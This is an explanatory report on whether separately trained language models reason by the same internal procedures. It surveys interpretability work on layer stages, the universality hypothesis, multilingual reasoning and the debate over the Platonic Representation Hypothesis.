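# Do AI models trained on different data reason in the same way?

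## What it would mean for models to share a form of reasoning

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, solve problems and argue a case. Companies and research groups train them separately, on different collections of text and by different methods. The models still agree on many answers, including ones that take several steps to work out, but they may not go through the same steps to reach them. Most research on whether they do comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Some comes from the psychology of reasoning, where researchers had long asked a similar question about people.

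A form of reasoning is the series of steps and operations that leads to a conclusion, apart from what the reasoning is about. Logic has the plainest illustration, one argument in three versions:

- All guns are weapons, and all weapons are dangerous, so all guns are dangerous.
- All guns are weapons, and all weapons are soft toys, so all guns are soft toys.
- All vuffs are feps, and all feps are kleegs, so all vuffs are kleegs.

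The three arguments have the same form (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) but different content. Most people would accept the one about dangerous guns. The one about soft toys has a false premise and an absurd conclusion, and the one about vuffs isn't about anything real. All three are still valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and language models with arguments like these. The argument about dangerous guns is close to one of theirs, and the other two use their method of keeping the logical structure while changing the subject matter or substituting invented words. They wrote twelve groups of four arguments, each group containing a believable and an unbelievable version of both a valid and an invalid argument. Without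 the invalid arguments, a reasoner who accepted every believable conclusion would appear to reason logically. For example, the conclusion of "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the transparent gems could all be sapphires.

The ideal behind such tests is that abstract reasoning ignores content. If X is bigger than Y, then Y is smaller than X, whatever X and Y are. People fall short of this ideal, and so did the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

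The form of an argument is different from the form of the reasoning someone uses to check it. The argument's form is on the page, but a reader might check it by replacing the nouns with letters or by drawing one circle inside another, and reach the same verdict either way.

This report is about deliberative reasoning, which takes several steps and uses the results of earlier steps in later ones. Recalling a single fact, such as the capital of France, does not qualify. Psychologists often reserve "deliberative" for slow, explicit thinking ("system 2") as opposed to quick intuition ("system 1"), but that boundary is hard to draw in a language model, which can work through intermediate results internally before it produces a word, or write them out. Here, both the internal and the written kind count as deliberative. Lampinen and colleagues observed that a single network can show both biased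 and consistent reasoning, depending on the context and the task's difficulty, and they suggested that a second, separate system may be unnecessary.

### Same answer, same procedure, same parts

Suppose two clerks add 27, 48 and 35. The first adds the units to get 20, writes 0 and carries 2, then adds the tens and the carried 2 to get 11, which gives 110. The second adds 27 and 48 to get 75, then adds 35 to get 110. They reach the same answer by different procedures, and only the second clerk produces 75 as an intermediate result.

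A third clerk also works digit by digit and carries in the same way, but uses an abacus where the first used a pencil. These two clerks share a procedure but almost no physical parts. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that mechanical devices and the silicon chips in mobile phones can likewise carry out the same algorithmic steps.

Saying that two models agree can mean three different things: that they give the same answers, that they follow the same procedure, or that they implement that procedure with the same parts. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar division for any system that processes information, and interpretability researchers have adopted it. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the computational level is the desired transformation of inputs into outputs, the algorithmic level is how the system represents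 those inputs and outputs and what algorithm it applies to them, and the implementational level is how all of this is realised in a physical or software medium. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the two lower levels the "what" and the "where" of an explanation.

People easily confuse these claims. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a match in behaviour can overstate how far two systems are equivalent, because different internal computations may produce similar outputs, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Models share a form of reasoning if they follow the same procedure, which takes more than agreeing on answers but doesn't require identical parts.

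Whether two procedures count as the same depends on how finely they are described. All three clerks, and a pocket calculator, fit the description "take in the numbers, combine them, report the sum", but no two clerks do the same thing in full detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the confusion over whether networks converge comes from comparisons that ignore the level of abstraction, and it reports common structure at an abstract level where earlier analyses had seen divergence. That finding is legitimate, but its worth depends on which ways of solving the task the abstract description excludes. If every successful solver must fit the description, fitting it is no evidence that networks solve the task in the same way.

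### What is inside a model, and how researchers look at it

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Pythia-14m, a very small model that researchers use for experiments, has six. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream: a running record for each token, which every layer reads and then adds to. In symbols, leaving out some rescaling,

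$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the record after layer $\ell$ and the two added terms are the contributions of that layer's two kinds of component. The attention term is the work of several attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every token available to it and copies information from the heavily weighted ones, so heads are the means by which material moves from one place in the text to another. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the record at each token separately, and often retrieves facts. Because every contribution is an addition, researchers can ask how much any one component put in.

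After the last layer, the model turns the record into a prediction of the next token. One run through the layers is a single pass. To write a paragraph, the model makes one pass for every token, and its earlier output becomes part of the input. Writing out steps can matter to the computation because a number the model has written is available to every later pass.

Researchers use the terms "feature" and "circuit" for structures they find inside a model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some concept, often a direction in the space of possible activity. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out one task.

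A researcher who suspects that a model keeps a running total can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information (say, the number 75) from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on 27 + 48 + 35, then on 37 + 58 + 10, and copies an internal value from the second run into the first at the place where the running total ought to be. A running total there would be 95 after the copying, and the model should now answer 130. An answer of 120 would suggest that the place holds only one of the two numbers, and an unchanged 110 that the value there makes no difference. In practice researchers score such experiments by degree, and Barez and colleagues give the usual measure:

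$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{original})}{M(\text{source}) - M(\text{original})}$$

$M$ is some measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and the source is the run that supplied the copied value. A score near 1 means the copied value accounted for most of the difference between the two runs, and a score near 0 means it accounted for almost none. When the two runs hardly differ, the denominator approaches zero and the score can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1.

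A steering vector is a less precise tool. It is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour, such as refusing requests, more or less frequent.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model has been further trained to write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before it answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so a model can acquire habits of reasoning from another model as well as from the original text.

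### Two tests for a common form

Content variation changes the subject matter, wording or language of a problem but keeps its logical structure, as in the three arguments about guns and vuffs. Training variation keeps the task but changes how the model is made: its data, architecture, training method, or the random seed that sets its initial parameters. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines an individual model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. An experimenter can vary each of these while holding the other two fixed.

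| | Counts for a common form | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content variation | The same intermediate results appear in the same order whatever the subject, and a value patched from a problem about guns works in a problem about vuffs | Different components do the work for different subjects, or the verdict follows the believability of the conclusion |
| Training variation | Models with different training pass through the same intermediate results, and interfering with a given step has the same effect in each | Models agree on the answers, but a step that one depends on is absent from another or idle in it |

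Accuracy alone is weak evidence in either test. Equal scores on believable and unbelievable arguments could come from two separate procedures that both happen to work, and a lower score on the unbelievable ones could come from a single procedure that makes more errors on strange material. Comparing the errors one by one and examining the models' internal computations both help.

Changing only the content of a problem is also difficult. Lampinen and colleagues had this trouble with the Wason selection task, in which participants decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion". Participants have to recognize that "shoes" is plural, which they couldn't do with an invented word. The researchers therefore had to write the rules with invented words in terms of having more or less of some made-up attribute, which calls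 for somewhat different inferences. A change in performance between the versions could then come from the different inferences as easily as from the content.

When two models reason alike, the strength of the evidence for a shared form of reasoning depends on how their training differed. If they had the same data and architecture and differed only in their random seeds, the evidence is weak. Trott treats a match between such models as the least that anyone hoping to generalise should expect. If even they differ, a form common to all models looks unlikely. Agreement between models trained on really different data would be much better evidence, but it is hard to find because much of the public web is open to every developer and some models learn from the outputs of others. Two models may therefore share a form of reasoning simply because they were trained on the same worked examples.

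Models could also pass one test and fail the other. They might all accept arguments more readily when the conclusions are believable, in which case they would share a form of reasoning, but it would depend on content. Or each model might use one procedure for every subject, but a different procedure from every other model.

Both tests usually begin with a guess at the procedure, like the running total. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model's activity can match a proposed algorithm without the model really implementing it. The paper proposes a way to judge whether two models implement the same algorithm that requires no description of the algorithm. A positive result would therefore leave the shared procedure unidentified.

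### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks converge on the same internal solutions predates today's language models. Its best-known statement is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI essay about image-classifying networks. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weighted connections join features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The last claim is the universality hypothesis.

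*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes its evidence as anecdotal. It reports units that respond to curves, and others that respond to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, a small variation in training data, since both are collections of photographs. The paper treats the hypothesis as probably true, but says more work is needed to show whether these cases are the rule or the exception.

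They also said that a proper demonstration would require researchers to characterise several features, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding units in two networks whose activations rise and fall together is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would do that too. By this standard of evidence, shared curve detectors fall far short of showing that models reason in the same way. Responding to a curve is an early step in perception, and two networks could share all such steps and still combine them differently.

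Later authors have restated the hypothesis in ways that matter for models trained on different data. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) applies it to models "trained on similar tasks". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) states it as the claim that networks trained on similar data converge, a version that makes no prediction about models whose data differ. The paper also describes the idea as useful but lacking an operational specification. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It divides that question into several and finds that their answers differ. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from a strong version, in which their internal representations converge too. A common form of reasoning requires only the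 weak version, which they also judge to be better supported.

Researchers disagree about how much the answer matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality a fundamental premise of the field and says efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed without it. Olah and colleagues had taken a milder view. If universality were true in the strongest sense, they imagined, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The milder view seems right, since an accurate account of one widely used model is worth having even if it fits no other. But such an account would take a lot of work to produce and would soon be out of date.

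Anyone who applies a finding from one model to another relies on some version of the hypothesis. This includes researchers who study a small model because the large one costs too much to analyse, and those who develop a way of controlling one model and hope to apply it to its successor. Trott gives a hypothetical example in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. A researcher reports that two attention heads in the fourth layer of Pythia-14m track which adjectives belong to which noun, and someone else then retrains the model from a different random seed. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this in the retrained model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Whatever carries over must be more general than the heads' layer and number.

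Trott proposes five respects in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, how deep in the network they are, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region they occupy in the space of possible weights. He treats a shared function as the minimum for correspondence. For a shared procedure, function and connections matter most, because together they amount to the steps and their order. Two models could differ in the other three respects and still reason alike. Reusing a steering vector or a patch requires a closer match, and Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

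## Whether models process a problem in the same stages from layer to layer

If models share an order of processing, their early, middle and late layers might do the same kinds of work within a single pass. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that models of different design and size go through the same four stages.

### Deleting, swapping and reading layers

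Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete layer $\ell$ by passing the stream on unchanged, $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. The researcher can also swap two adjacent layers, so that layer $\ell+1$ runs before layer $\ell$. The swap should worsen predictions a lot if layer $\ell+1$ depends on the output of layer $\ell$, and only a little if the two layers make separate contributions.

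Lad and colleagues did both to the layers of eight models, four from OpenAI's GPT-2 family and four from the Pythia family, using ordinary text from a large general collection called the Pile. They counted how often the altered model still had the same favourite for the next token. They also measured how far the whole prediction had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

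where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to token $t$. It is zero when the two predictions are identical.

The models kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped. That range can't apply to the first layer, because interfering with it ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, though not in GPT-2. Both interventions did little harm in the middle layers. Swapping did less harm there than deleting, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order.

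The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a provisional answer from each layer. Normally only the last layer's record goes through the model's final conversion into token probabilities. The lens applies that conversion early:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\text{Norm}$ rescales the record, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital of France is", the lens might show unrelated words at layer 5 and "Paris" at layer 25. The lens can miss information in earlier layers because the model learned $W_U$ for decoding the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently.

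### The four stages

Models often receive a long word such as "refurbishments" as several fragments. The early layers join these fragments, and the parts of names, into whole units, a stage called detokenization. Layers in this stage are extremely sensitive to deletion, and their attention goes mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that moves information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one.

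Feature engineering then builds up what the text means in context. To locate this stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Near the peak, the logit lens still showed predictions spread thinly over many tokens, so the model has information about meaning well before it settles on a next word. A rise in probe accuracy with little progress in prediction marks the stage.

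Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint, where the lens's prediction begins to narrow and approach the final one. The same layers contain growing numbers of prediction neurons, single units in the MLPs that raise the probability of particular tokens. The name reflects the idea that many of these neurons contribute to one prediction. Lad and colleagues used probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing", and a probe that read a group of them outperformed one that read any single neuron.

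Prediction neurons are densest at about 85% of the model's depth. After that, suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, begin to outnumber them, and the MLPs' contributions to the record grow. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, in which the model removes information it no longer needs and rules out unlikely tokens. When they made a model run a block of five late layers twice, its predictions became even more concentrated on a few tokens.

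Lad and colleagues looked for these signs in up to 16 models from five families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The families were trained on different text (Microsoft's Phi models largely on textbook-style material), so the common pattern is some evidence that models trained on different data go through similar stages. But the families also differ in size and architecture, and the study did not isolate what causes the differences between them, which can be large. For example, the best Phi models had several times the density of prediction and suppression neurons found in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

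### Later tests of the stages

Further research supports detokenization as a stage. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some aspects of it can be seen in a model's weights without running the model on any text. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same two steps in twelve models working on English. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding fragment to the last fragment of the word, and the MLP in the same layer combines the two. This happens within the first 6 to 30% of the layers, and how far it extends depends on how the model represents token positions, not on its size.

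The most thorough test of the later stages is *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), who worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times as large as any in the earlier study. They found one sharp change near the middle rather than a series of stages. Layers in the second half added much less to the record, relative to its size, than layers in the first half. They then skipped layers for only the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on predictions for the later part. Skipping second-half layers, apart from a few at the very top, made almost no difference, although the second half mattered a good deal for the token the model was about to produce. The second half of the network seems mostly to finish the current prediction and to compute little that later tokens use.

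This is consistent with prediction ensembling and residual sharpening, but it isn't evidence that they are separate stages. Csordás and colleagues also question one piece of evidence for the early stages, Lad and colleagues' finding that attention to the previous five tokens declines gradually with depth. The decline might only mean that heads in deeper layers attend to tokens further back, or to more tokens at once, so it doesn't establish that the model has finished gathering context.

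Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activity in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The larger model appears to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. But both models come from the same developer and model family, so this result provides little evidence about models trained on different data.

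### The same problem in different languages

Translation is a convenient way to vary content. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages to three Qwen reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At every layer, they used the logit lens to find where the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model might produce.

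Within each model, the curves of rank against layer were similar in all 11 languages, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is largely independent of language. The curves differed between models, with the correct answer becoming prominent earlier in the larger ones, in the intermediate layers. This difference seems to conflict slightly with the match that Csordás and colleagues found between a small and a large Qwen, but the two results are compatible if corresponding layers do similar work and the answer becomes readable at different depths.

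The curves do not fully support the conclusion about language. They track only the first token of the answer, which may be just the first digit of a number, and they show no intermediate results, so two different procedures that finish at the same depth would produce the same curve. Accuracy also varied widely between languages. When Liu and colleagues cut the written reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged 0.75 across these cuts in English and 0.38 in Swahili. The model's internal activity for German resembled that for English whether or not the answer was right, but its activity for Swahili resembled that for English less closely.

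Some of the early answers may come from memory rather than reasoning. Liu and colleagues took problems that the models could solve without writing any reasoning and changed one number in each. The models still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on roughly 30% of the edited problems. About a tenth of the edited problems had the same answer as before, so this figure overstates memorization, but recall probably contributes to the curves.

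In *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and asked for the final result. They measured how much attention Qwen1.5-1.8B gave each part of the sentence at each layer. Attention rose and fell across the layers in a similar pattern in both languages, but the amounts differed. Subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and the words "then" and "therefore" received more in English.

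Wang and colleagues also reversed the chains, so that the effect came first ("Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats"). Accuracy fell slightly in English and sharply in Chinese. Their explanation is that effect-first sentences are rare in Chinese, so the model has learned to treat whatever comes first as the cause. Their accuracy results for other models don't support this as a general rule.

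| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |

The three larger Qwen models did slightly better on the reversed Chinese chains than on the normal ones. Mistral-7B, from another developer, showed the same drop, but smaller. The task is also a weak test of causal reasoning, because the right answer is always the last event in a normal chain and the first in a reversed one. A model that had learned only to repeat the last event would do well on normal chains and badly on reversed ones. A large attention weight, like a successful probe, also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

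The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that processing follows a similar course from layer to layer in different languages, with differences in detail that sometimes accompanied differences in accuracy.

Any such comparison has to ensure that the model is reasoning in the language of the prompt. Liu and colleagues did so by starting each written trace in the intended language. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, only instructed the models to use it, and one of their models was the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen. When told to reason in Bengali, it did so 97.9% of the time on the easiest problems but only 1.6% of the time on problems one level harder, while its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped reasoning in the language.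 Shafique and Marchisio attribute such gains to a shift into the model's dominant language. A researcher who looked only at the prompts and answers could easily conclude that the model had reasoned the same way in two languages.

### Stages of prediction and steps of reasoning

Lad and colleagues found their four stages on ordinary text, most of which calls for no deliberation. The stages describe how a model predicts a comma as much as how it predicts a sum. Suppose one model adds 27, 48 and 35 digit by digit, carrying as it goes, while another adds 27 and 48 to get 75 and then adds 35. Both have to take in the numbers, work on them, turn the result into a prediction and sharpen it. The two procedures differ within the feature engineering stage, so the four-stage description doesn't distinguish them.

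The task partly determines the order of the stages. A transformer starts with tokens and has to end with probabilities for the next token, so it must take in the input early and settle the output late. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) draws a parallel between the four stages and the processing in models that make predictions from tables of data rather than text. The parallel is loose, since some of those models can work without their early layers, but it suggests that deep networks generally follow this kind of order when making predictions. The positions and abruptness of the changes between stages are less predictable than their order, and more informative.

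If a model writes out its working, the steps are spread over many passes through its layers. It goes through all of them to write 75 and again to write 110, so the order of the layers can't be the order of the steps. Whether models plan, explore and verify in the same order in their written working is a separate question.

If a model works out the answer in a single pass, its steps do have to fit into the layers, and one step can use the result of another only if it happens in a later layer. Csordás and colleagues reasoned that problems with more steps should therefore make more use of deep layers. They tested this with a depth score,

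$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on what the model computes for later tokens. The score rises when deeper layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to connect. In an arithmetic example given to a smaller Llama model, every number and operator mattered until about the middle of the network, with no sign that later steps took place in later layers. The models seem to follow much the same timetable however many steps a problem has.

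The samples were small, with 20 problems at each level, and averaging over layers could hide a short sequence of steps within a narrow band. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies repeatedly found mathematics to be an exception to the finding that models tolerate losing layers. This would be expected if, in mathematics, some layers depend on the results of others. How well a model tolerates losing layers on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how it handles problems with several steps.

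Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on only mathematics problems, and these models used deeper layers for later steps. This effect mostly did not appear when they further trained an existing Llama model. They tried only a few examples, but the contrast suggests that training can determine whether a model's layers follow the steps of a problem.

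## Whether similar internal representations imply similar reasoning

Two models could go through the same stages and still encode a problem differently at each one. A model encodes an input at each layer as a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers have compared these lists across many separately trained networks. Some expect representations to become more alike as models improve. If they do, models trained on different data would at least reason from similar representations, though they could still process them differently.

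### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene. On this view, a model trained only on photographs and another trained only on text could both come to represent the scene itself.

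They gave three reasons to expect separately trained models to learn similar representations. First, a model that does many tasks needs a representation that works for all of them, and fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Second, small models may be unable to express the best representation and so learn different substitutes, while large models are more likely to be able to express it. Third, training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger models, so when several representations would work, separately trained models should tend to learn the same simple one.

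These reasons depend on one another. A larger model can express more good solutions but also more odd ones, so without the preference for simplicity, extra size might make models less alike. The reasons also concern representations, and extending them to procedures takes a further argument. For example, neither of the clerks' two procedures for adding three numbers is obviously simpler. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that models that receive different information may never converge fully, since touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The same could be true of two language models if only one was trained on text about a particular subject.

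In new experiments, they compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models varied more. They then gave language models captions from Wikipedia and gave vision models the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. Language models with a closer match also scored higher on common-sense questions and grade-school mathematics. This is the study's most direct evidence about reasoning, but it is weak, because a generally better model could improve on both measures for unrelated reasons.

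### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare the representations of two models by giving both the same inputs and checking which inputs each model represents similarly. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the 300th value in one model has no particular relation to the 300th in the other, and the two representations often differ in length.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, does this for all the inputs at once. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ inputs, holding one model's activity, and let $Y$ be the same table for the other model. After subtracting the average from every column,

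$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The calculation is equivalent to listing how similar each pair of inputs is inside one model, making the same list for the other model, and measuring how well the lists agree. A score of 1 means that the lists match apart from a scale factor, and 0 means that nothing in $X$ correlates with anything in $Y$. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activity leaves the score unchanged.

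The nearest-neighbour measure ignores most of this information. For each input $i$, a researcher finds the $k$ inputs that model $A$ places closest to it, does the same for model $B$, and counts how many appear in both sets:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose $k=1$ and there are four word problems: one addition and one subtraction about apples, and one of each about trains. In model A, the nearest neighbour of each problem is the other problem on the same subject. In model B, this is also true of the apple problems, but the nearest neighbour of each train problem is the apple problem with the same operation. The two models agree on two of the four problems, which gives a score of 0.5. Each problem has three possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would average about a third.

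Another model that grouped all four problems by subject would score 1 with model A. The two models might still add and subtract by different procedures, because they agree only on which problems share a subject. Even a perfect score on this measure can therefore give no information about how the models reason.

### What survives a correction for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance affects the two measures differently. For nearest neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of inputs. This is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the size of the model. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of values in the representation, so it is usually higher for larger models, which tend to have larger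 representations.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 pairs of layers, and two with 40 each have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a photograph of a bridge might go with a caption about a dog, and to recompute the best score many times. A high percentile of the shuffled scores serves as a threshold $c$, and the calibrated score is

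$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, CKA and similar global measures mostly stopped rising with model size. Models still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with a narrower "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which things are close to each other.

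This correction weakens the original evidence less than it might seem to. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA and relied on nearest neighbours instead. The narrower hypothesis mostly limits the claim to what the nearest-neighbour measure supported.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and records only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that records only which inputs are related. They drew each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links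 that the two models' trees shared. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the overlap generally grew with model size, even after calibration.

They then required the two models to agree on distances as well. Each shared link counted in proportion to

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau=0.01$, a mismatch of just 1% cuts a link's weight to 37%. Only 5.8% of the original neighbour score and 5.5% of the tree score survived at this setting. A stricter standard was bound to lower the scores, but the growth with model size flattened too. You and colleagues concluded that structure converges, both locally and globally, and that geometry converges much less.

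*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied to both studies in October. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one.

Their reply about calibration matters more. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on how many independent directions a layer's activity varies in. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matched best. If the threshold rises with model size at least as fast as the raw score, calibration can remove or even reverse a real trend. Shi and colleagues measured each trend as a rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models,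 where 1 means that every larger model scores higher and −1 means that every larger model scores lower.

| Model family | Trend in CKA before calibration | Trend after calibrating the best match |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their own evidence for it is limited. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families included only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depended on how the researchers rescaled the models' activity beforehand. With a simpler method than the original study's, the middle-layer trend for BLOOMZ changed from 0.70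 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours, even though all sides treat the neighbour trend as the sturdiest finding.

### How fine the agreement is

The studies above mostly compared 1,024 images and captions, a set so small that even an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to a million and then to 15 million. When they compared each input's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In a small set, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models find it. In a large set, the models find different but reasonable matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same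 make for the language model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a set of millions are much closer than the ten nearest in a set of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues give much the same explanation, and found that the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The two groups still differ over what counts as convergence. Both results are consistent with vision and language models representing broad categories similarly but differing in the details within them.

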